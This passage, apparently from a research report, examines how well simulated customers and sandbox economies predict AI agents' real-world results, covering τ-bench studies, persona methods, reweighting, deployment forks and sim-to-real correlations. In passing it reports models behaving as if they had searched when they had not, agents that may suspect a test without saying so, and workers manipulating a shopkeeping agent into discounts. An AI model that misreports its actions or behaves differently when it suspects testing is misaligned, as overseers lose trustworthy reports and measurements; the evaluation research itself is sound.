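Simulated customers make the agent's job easier mainly by telling it what it needs to know. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. One person who wanted to return an air purifier gave details only when asked and needed eight turns. GPT-4o answered the same questions in full sentences and finished in three turns. People also complained when the agent made a mistake, while simulated customers more often apologized or suggested something else.

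*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) describes a case where this difference changed the result. The customer has paid $258.97 for earbuds with the wrong water-resistance rating. The instruction is to exchange them for the cheapest other pair in the same order, which costs $232.49. The shop sells a suitable pair for $226.49, but it is not in the order.

The person playing this customer asked for the right rating and told the agent to "pick the cheapest option", without mentioning the order. The agent proposed the $226.49 pair and a refund of $32.48. The person said yes, and the agent scored 0.

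GPT-5.4 mini then played the same customer with the same agent. This time the agent listed both pairs and pointed out which one was in the order. The simulated customer chose that pair and received a refund of $26.48, and the agent scored 1. The agent also made the correct exchange in two more runs. This simulated customer never forgot part of its request, so these runs didn't test how the agent handles someone who does.

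But it is debatable whether the agent failed the human customer, who saved an extra $6 and approved the exchange. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, people considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the software scored as failures. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and blamed the customer for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of the simulated ones. Some of these human errors would probably disappear in a real shop, because participants can lose track of an instruction that someone else wrote, while real customers are less likely to misremember what they want. The success rates with people are therefore not the true rates for a real shop, though they are a better guide than the simulated ones.

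Neither study tested agents with customers acting in bad faith. The participants played honest customers and had nothing to gain by cheating the shop, unlike the office workers who talked Anthropic's shopkeeping agent into discounts. Where customers can profit from manipulating an agent, simulated success rates may differ even more from those with real people.

### Better models as customers

A more capable model does not reliably make a more realistic customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared their index with the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of general ability. Among OpenAI's models, realism tended to rise with ability, and the index went from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. In other families it often did not. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude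 Opus 4 scored 59.2.

Training is a likely reason that simulated shoppers differ from real people. Developers train models to be helpful assistants, and *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) argues that this makes simulated users cooperative too. A model can become a better assistant without getting better at playing an impatient shopper.

### Attempts to correct the bias

The simplest correction is to tell the simulated customer to behave differently. When Seshadri and colleagues told it to limit its politeness, the average error in success rates fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer a name and city from a particular country reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya. Some of these shifts may be noise, because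 the researchers also re-sorted the tasks by difficulty after each change.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a fuller prompt that asked GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

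*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* replaces handwritten prompts with an automated search. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates customer personas, and the search keeps the versions whose personas produce conversations that resemble real ones. Human judges judged the resulting customers to be human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as the default simulated customers.

Kantharuban and Mueller took a different approach. Their system, CUE, turns a recorded conversation into a numerical description of how the customer behaved, and then into instructions such as keeping replies very brief. They tested several methods against 483 of the human conversations from Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. The table shows how far each simulated success rate was from the human one, in percentage points:

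| Model playing the customer | No persona | Personas from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 45 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9 | 22 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 34 | 12 |

The personas that people found convincing made the success rate less accurate with all three models. CUE helped with one model, made no difference with another and made results worse with the third. In the earbud task, it reproduced the person's mistake in one run out of three. Kantharuban and Mueller were testing a rival method in their own setup, which may not have suited it. Still, their results are good evidence that a simulated customer can sound human without producing the same outcomes as real people.

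Realistic personas may be more useful for training agents than for measuring them. In a trial with live users, *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reports 23% higher task success for agents trained on its personas than for the default baselines. An agent can learn from practice with difficult simulated customers even if real customers are difficult less often.

### When rankings hold

If easy customers raise every agent's success rate by about the same amount, the ranking of agents stays the same. The ranking can change if easy customers help some agents more than others. Suppose agent A uses the shop's tools more accurately, while agent B is better at asking for missing details. With customers who volunteer everything, A might succeed 80% of the time and B 75%. With customers who don't, A might drop to 60% and B only to 68%.

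The two human studies of τ-bench cannot show how often such reversals occur, because each had people talk to only one agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this more directly on a different kind of work, building things like websites, games and design files for users. They ranked nine agents by how satisfied real users were and checked whether six simulated users produced the same ranking.

The best simulated user's ranking of the nine agents had a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with the real ranking. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so without ties, 30 pairs were in the right order and six were reversed. Guessing would get about 18 right. A simulated user running on Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.44, or 26 pairs right and ten reversed, though it matched real users' overall behavior more closely. The simulated user from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, did worse than either on a ranking score that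 also counts the gaps between agents.

Rankings can fail because a simulated user is too easily pleased. In one example, a user asked for a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the image files, while the other only wrote prompts for making them in a different program. The simulated user called both results "perfect". τ-bench is partly protected against this because it scores the database, not the customer's opinion, but a customer who approves the wrong exchange still affects the database and therefore the score.

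Simulated users may also favor one agent over others. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told a simulated user to excuse one agent's errors, that agent's rank shifted, and none of the four earlier evaluation methods they tested detected the problem. Nobody would give that instruction in a real test, but language models sometimes prefer text written by copies of themselves. A test could therefore have a similar bias if the same model runs both the simulated customer and one of the competing agents.

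The direction of an effect seems to depend less on the choice of simulator than exact scores do. *HAS-Bench* (2026) measures how much agents gain from working with a simulated human partner. On 60 tasks, the partner improved results in every tested combination of agent and simulator, although GPT-4.1's success rate ranged from 26.7% to 40.0% depending on which model played the partner. But these results only show agreement among simulators. If the simulators are all more forthcoming than real people, they could all overstate how much a human partner helps.

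## How to build a sandbox economy whose results can be defended

A designer can defend a sandbox's results by stating the deployment and the claim, listing the simplifications, running simple programs as baselines, changing one simplification at a time, predicting the field result, and then checking the prediction. This is a better defense than a realistic appearance, because simulated customers can sound human and still produce the wrong success rate.

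### Start from the decision

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to answer customers and grant discounts. The shop needs a claim that specifies the model version, the prompt, the tools, the customers, the period and the quantity to measure, because "Is the agent ready?" is too vague to test. For example, the shop might claim that the agent will lose money on fewer than 5% of the customers it serves in its first month.

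The shop also has to decide what must carry over from the sandbox to deployment. To choose between two agents, it only needs the sandbox to rank them correctly, but to support the 5% claim, it needs an accurate rate. The shop should write down in advance which result would stop the launch, because people can easily explain away a bad result once they have seen it.

### Simplifications and the errors they cause

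The designer then lists the simplifications and works out which way each is likely to push the result. For a shop or market, the list might include these:

| Simplification | Likely error |
|---|---|
| Customers say clearly what they want | Success rate too high |
| Customers never bargain | Losses too low |
| Every product has a guaranteed level of sales | Profit too high |
| Customers never return | Honesty too low, if the agent values repeat business |
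| The prompt demands profit at any cost | Misconduct too high |
| Trading stops after a fixed number of turns | Too few trades |
| The agent suspects a simulation | Depends on what it thinks the test measures |

A simplified test can be useful if you know which way the simplification skews the result. If the agent loses money on 8% of customers when nobody bargains, the rate will probably be higher with real customers, and the shop can drop the 5% claim without building a more realistic test. If the agent loses money on only 2%, the shop has learned much less, because the rate may be low only because nobody bargained.

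Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, offer a checklist for finding simplifications. They define the gap for an agent π as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π),

where ψₛ is the agent's score in simulation and ψᵣ is its score on the same measure in the real environment. They sort the causes under four headings from reinforcement learning:

- Observation is what the agent sees. Real customers make typing errors and write in many languages.
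- Action is what the agent can do. A real company may have several tools with nearly identical names.
- Transition is what happens after the agent acts. A real payment system sometimes times out.
- Reward is what counts as success. A benchmark may ignore the time and money an agent spends.

A designer who goes through these headings is less likely to overlook something, but the framework is mostly a research agenda. Liu and colleagues give data only for the observation gap. In a study they cite, GPT-5 made errors in 13.5% of tool calls for requests in English and 28.5% for requests in Chinese. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the rate rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often chose the right tool but filled in its fields in Chinese, where the software expected English. These figures show that the language of a request matters, but they come from two versions of a test, so they don't measure how results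 would differ in deployment.

The headings also fit markets less well than they fit a single agent using tools. From one agent's point of view, customers, suppliers and rivals are all part of the transition, so a customer who haggles and a payment that fails go under the same heading. Smith's division at least separates the traders from the rules. Simulation awareness has no obvious place in the framework. It could go under observation, since something the agent saw must have made it suspicious, but adding typing errors to the customers' messages would not necessarily remove the suspicion.

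A single figure for the gap can also hide large errors that cancel out. As a rule of thumb for combining flaws, Caban proposes multiplying the share of valid information that survives each stage of a test. If the tasks preserve 70%, the simulated users 80% and the scoring 75%, only 42% remains. The rule is a useful warning that moderate flaws compound, but it treats every flaw as a loss, so it cannot represent errors that cancel out. Caban also could not estimate the scoring figure for any of the five benchmark setups examined.

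### Baselines and narrower tests

Before testing any model, the designer should run simple programs in the sandbox, as Gode and Sunder did with random bidders. The online shop could try one program that grants discounts at random and another that refuses them all. As long as list prices are above cost, the second program never loses money on a sale, so it would meet the 5% target even if it drove customers away. This baseline would show that the shop also needs to track sales and total profit.

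Simple programs show what a low score looks like. It also helps to know the highest possible score, which nobody has calculated for Vending-Bench. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) introduces three smaller business tasks for which software can calculate the best answer. In the procurement task, the agent buys bundles of products within a budget and has to learn from feedback how useful each product is. In the scheduling task, it assigns workers to jobs without knowing either side's preferences. In the pricing task, it sets prices while demand shifts in a regular pattern that it has to discover. Each task lasts up to 100 periods, and the agent can keep notes between them.

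The pricing score is the agent's profit over the last 50 periods divided by the largest possible profit. The scheduling score has a random baseline built in. After each assignment, the agent hears about some of the worker-job pairs that would both prefer each other to their current match. Its score is

1 − (such pairs in its final assignment) / (average number in a random assignment).

If a random assignment leaves 40 such pairs on average and the agent's assignment leaves 10, the agent scores 0.75. An agent that does worse than random gets a negative score.

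Fish and colleagues tested eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025, with 12 versions of each task at each of three difficulty levels. GPT-5 did best at scheduling, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best at procurement and pricing. The older o4-mini came third in procurement but sixth in pricing. A general ranking of business ability could therefore mislead a company that needs an agent to set prices. Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged 99.6% on the hardest procurement level, so that level can no longer separate the best models. Fish and colleagues can fix this by generating larger problems.

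*EconEvals* also includes "litmus tests" for choices that have no single right answer, such as whether to divide work efficiently or equally. Each test reports the model's tendency, a reliability score that measures whether its choices are consistent, and a competency score that measures whether it can do the task when given one clear goal. The competency score would help collusion researchers tell whether a model set a high price deliberately or by mistake.

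Narrow tasks are even further from a real business than a fuller simulation is. No customer in *EconEvals* lies or asks for a refund, and its scores have not yet been compared with results in real firms. The tasks are most useful alongside a fuller simulation. If an agent earns little in Vending-Bench, its *EconEvals* scores could suggest whether it is bad at setting prices or at choosing what to buy.

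### One change at a time

Next, the designer removes the simplifications one at a time and measures how much the result changes. If adding late deliveries leaves the shop's loss rate at 2%, the sandbox can do without them. If adding bargaining raises the rate to 10%, the designer should spend time making the bargaining realistic. When two things change together, nobody can tell which one mattered, as happened with the language-model versions of Smith's market, where both the model and the matching rule differed between studies.

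Changing one thing at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. Hiding what the shop paid for each product does little harm if nobody bargains, and bargaining may do little harm if the agent knows those costs, but together they could lead the agent to sell below cost every day. Testing every combination of seven simplifications would take 2⁷ = 128 versions of the sandbox, while testing them one at a time takes eight. A sensible compromise is to add tests for only the pairs that seem likely to interact, then test the complete package, as the FCC's testbed trials did.

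### Adjusting for a different mix of customers

Some differences between a sandbox and a deployment can be corrected by arithmetic. Suppose the agent loses money on 2% of ordinary customers and 30% of hagglers. If hagglers make up 10% of the sandbox's customers, the overall loss rate is

0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 30% = 4.8%,

which is just within the shop's limit. If 60% of the real shop's customers haggle, the rate is

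0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 30% = 18.8%.

The agent treats each kind of customer exactly as before. The loss rate is almost four times as high only because the mix of customers has changed.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when this kind of reweighting is justified. In their main example, researchers measure a treatment's effect on each age group in Los Angeles and want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older. The transport formula is

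P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z),

where the sum runs over the groups z. Here y is the outcome, do(x) means that someone deliberately applies treatment x, and the star marks the place the prediction is for. In the shop, x is putting the agent in charge, y is a loss, and z is the type of customer. The formula takes the loss rates from the sandbox and the shares of each customer type from the real shop.

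The formula is correct only if each group's rate is the same in the sandbox and in deployment. If simulated hagglers give up sooner than real ones, the 30% and the 18.8% are both too low.

Reweighting can also give the wrong answer if people are grouped by the wrong trait. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers recorded people's language skills but not their age, although only age affects how they respond to the treatment. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, people with the same skills will differ in age between the two cities, and reweighting by skill will give the wrong answer. The shop could make a similar mistake if it sorted customers by chat length, because long chats might come mostly from hagglers in the sandbox and from confused customers in the real shop.

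The treatment can also change the mix of customers. An agent that gives generous discounts may attract hagglers, so the shop needs to know what share of customers will haggle once the agent is running. If 10% of customers haggled with the human staff and 60% haggle with the agent, weights from last year's records would predict a loss rate of 4.8% when the true rate is 18.8%.

Reweighting fails if the sandbox has no hagglers, because the designer then knows only the 2% loss rate for ordinary customers and has no rate for hagglers to weight. If 60% of customers in deployment are hagglers, the overall loss rate could be anything from 0.8%, if the agent never loses money on them, to 60.8%, if it always does.

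Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, saw an agent make a similar mistake with missing data. After GPT-5.5 took over from Gemini 3.1 Pro at the company's Stockholm café, Andon Labs staff asked it to justify the opening hours. It found no past sales outside those hours and took this as proof that the schedule was ideal, even though the café had never been open at any other time.

A sandbox with only a few hagglers is not much better. If the agent loses money on six out of 20, its true loss rate with hagglers could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%, which puts the shop's overall rate between about 8% and 33%. The designer can avoid this by including far more hagglers than the shop expects, then using the formula to weight them by their expected share of customers.

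### What a few clean runs can rule out

Developers often run a simulation only a few times because each run is expensive. If an agent fails in a share p of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
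|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Each average on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard comes from five runs. Even five runs without a failure can't rule out that the agent fails almost half the time. A simulated year with Claude Opus 5.5 costs $476, so 300 runs would cost about $143,000.

Counting customers instead of runs makes the sample look larger than it is. The outcomes of 500 customers in one simulated month are not independent, because the agent may adopt a bad discount policy on the first day and apply it to everyone. Several separate runs of the month would give a better idea of how often that happens.

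### Replaying a moment from a real business

This problem is even worse in real deployments, since a company usually has only one shop with one history. Petersson calls it the "N equals one" problem. Andon Labs has tried to solve it with environment forks, which continue a real deployment's history in simulation.

The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes how Andon Labs gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok a radio station each, with $20 and the same starting prompt. The models chose the music, talked to listeners and had to find their own sponsors. In June 2026, Gemini's station apologized for playing a listener's request, "Erika", which had been the best-known marching song of the Nazi-era German army. The incident showed that an AI host could make this mistake, but not how often it would.

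Andon Labs then replayed the request. A fork of this kind works as follows:

1. The agent works in the real business, and the software records its messages, notes and actions.
2. The testers choose a moment to study, such as the arrival of the song request.
3. They copy the agent's history and its surroundings as they were at that moment.
4. They start the copy, with software now playing the listeners and other outside parties.
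5. They go back to the same moment and repeat it, using the same model or a different one.

Andon Labs ran 25 trials with each of four models. Petersson's slides show that Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. A model that refused all 25 times might still play the song up to 11% of the time, and Gemini's true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. But chance can't explain the difference between Gemini and the two models that always refused. In some trials, Gemini mentioned the song's history and the need for care in its reasoning but still played the song.

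The rate measured for Gemini may not apply to the model that made the original mistake. The replay used Gemini 3.5 Flash, but Android Authority lists the station's model as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A fork lets researchers repeat a real situation with an agent whose past actually happened. Petersson reports that forking dramatically reduces simulation awareness, especially in the first few turns, but gives no figures. In a live demonstration, he asked a copy of the agent that runs Andon Labs' San Francisco store whether it was in a simulation. It replied that it was running "a very real store". This answer is encouraging but weak evidence, since an agent can have suspicions it does not mention.

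Everything after the fork is still simulated. This matters little when the agent has to make an immediate choice, such as whether to play a song, but much more when the question is whether a large order of stock will sell over the next month. That answer depends on simulated customers, which have the same faults here as in other simulations.

Language models can also make mistakes when they simulate the business's records. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the current state of a software system, a command and the code that carries it out, and asked them to predict the new state. When the command should change nothing, the models were right at least 97% of the time. When it should change one or two things, DeepSeek-V3.2 got the whole state right in only 22% of cases, and this fell to 4% when it should change seven or more. The scoring was strict, with a single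 wrong detail counted as a failure, and the models ran without extended reasoning. Still, a designer would do better to let ordinary software track stock and cash, and use language models only to play people.

The radio replay has two further limits. When Opus 4.8 took over a copy of Gemini's station, it presumably inherited a history that Gemini had written, and it might have behaved differently at its own station. Andon Labs also chose this moment because something had gone wrong, so the replay shows how often each model would play this song when asked this way, not how often it would play an unsuitable song in a normal week. Estimating the weekly rate would require forks from many randomly chosen moments.

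### A forecast before the launch

OpenAI has tried something close to this with ordinary conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took random ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted the bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave in 20 ways after release.

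The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were fixed before the real rates were examined, although the forecasting method had been updated after the model's release. Across three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehavior are much more common than others, and a forecast can achieve a high correlation just by getting those differences right.

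Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a simple baseline, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer to the actual rate in only 11 of 20 categories and was no better overall. It was more useful when behavior changed substantially, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In a separate comparison of large changes, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

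The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the real service. Without these differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, even though the conversations came from an older model. This is a good reason for the online shop to test its agent in the exact harness it plans to deploy.

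Williams and colleagues also measured how realistic their simulations looked. In a test on coding work, a model mistook simulated records for real ones 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5% after the researchers gave the tool simulator more information, such as the original code and examples of past tool responses. At 50%, the model would have been guessing. Anthropic uses a similar measure, the "realism win rate", for its own tests. Such measures can show whether an agent is likely to notice the simulation, but an undetectable simulation might still give the wrong rates.

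The shop should therefore write down a forecast for the field result itself. It might predict a first-month loss rate of 18.8%, with a range of 8% to 33%, and record a simple forecast beside it, such as the human staff's loss rate last month. If the simple forecast is closer to the actual rate, the sandbox has added little to what the shop already knew.

### Agreement between simulator and reality

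One correct forecast could be luck, so robotics researchers check a simulator by testing several programs both in simulation and on a real robot, then calculating how closely the two sets of scores agree. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) reports such a test of nine navigation programs. The researchers set up cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room, scanned the room to make a virtual copy, and had each program steer a robot between the same points in both. The 405 real trips took about 40 hours.

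Kadian and colleagues measured agreement with the Pearson correlation between the simulated and real scores. It is close to 1 if real scores rise with simulated scores in a nearly straight line, and close to 0 if the two have no linear relationship. For the success rate, it was only 0.18. Nearly every program almost always reached its goal in the simulator, but success rates on the real robot varied widely.

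A flaw in the simulator was largely responsible. When the virtual robot hit a wall, it slid along it, and the programs had learned to use this to cut corners. The real robot stopped when it touched anything. Turning off the sliding, in a search that also varied how imprecisely the virtual robot moved, produced these changes:

| Measure | Original simulator | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
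| Correlation for efficiency of the route | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of programs in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

The new figures are probably too favorable, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings that best matched the same real trips they used to calculate the correlation. Even without this tuning, a correlation of 0.844 from only nine programs would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97.

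The search also found that the simulator predicted best when the virtual robot moved with perfect precision, although no real robot does. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the imprecision was wrong. Adding a realistic feature can therefore make a sandbox less accurate if the designer gets the details wrong. A shop simulation with badly modeled hagglers might predict worse than one that uses a plain formula instead.

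Later papers on robot simulators report higher correlations. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 with the results of 752 real attempts to pick up objects, but its estimates for opening and closing things are less certain because it had fewer real results for them. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for general handling of objects, but 0.74 when all its tasks are included. A correlation for one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to another, and a sandbox that predicts how well agents set prices may not predict how well they handle refunds.

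Loss rates in the sandbox can be wrong even if they correlate perfectly with loss rates in the field. If every agent's sandbox rate were ten times its field rate, the correlation would still be 1, but a shop testing the 5% claim could wrongly reject a good agent.

No correlation of this kind appears to have been published for any sandbox economy. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the simulated environments used to train and test agents, says that researchers have done too little work on measuring fidelity. The closest result is the comparison that ranked nine agents by the satisfaction of real and simulated users, but those agents built websites and designs rather than trading. Andon Labs can't yet calculate a figure for Vending-Bench because it has not tested several models in its real businesses under the same conditions.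 The Stockholm café's results improved a little when it changed from Gemini to GPT, but Gemini had run the café during the unusual publicity of its opening.

An online retailer could produce the first such figure by randomly assigning real customers to six or more agents that differ only in which model they use, running the same agents in its sandbox, and publishing both sets of results. To avoid the weakness in Kadian and colleagues' figures, it would have to fix the sandbox's settings before seeing the field results, or test the final settings on agents it had not used to choose them.
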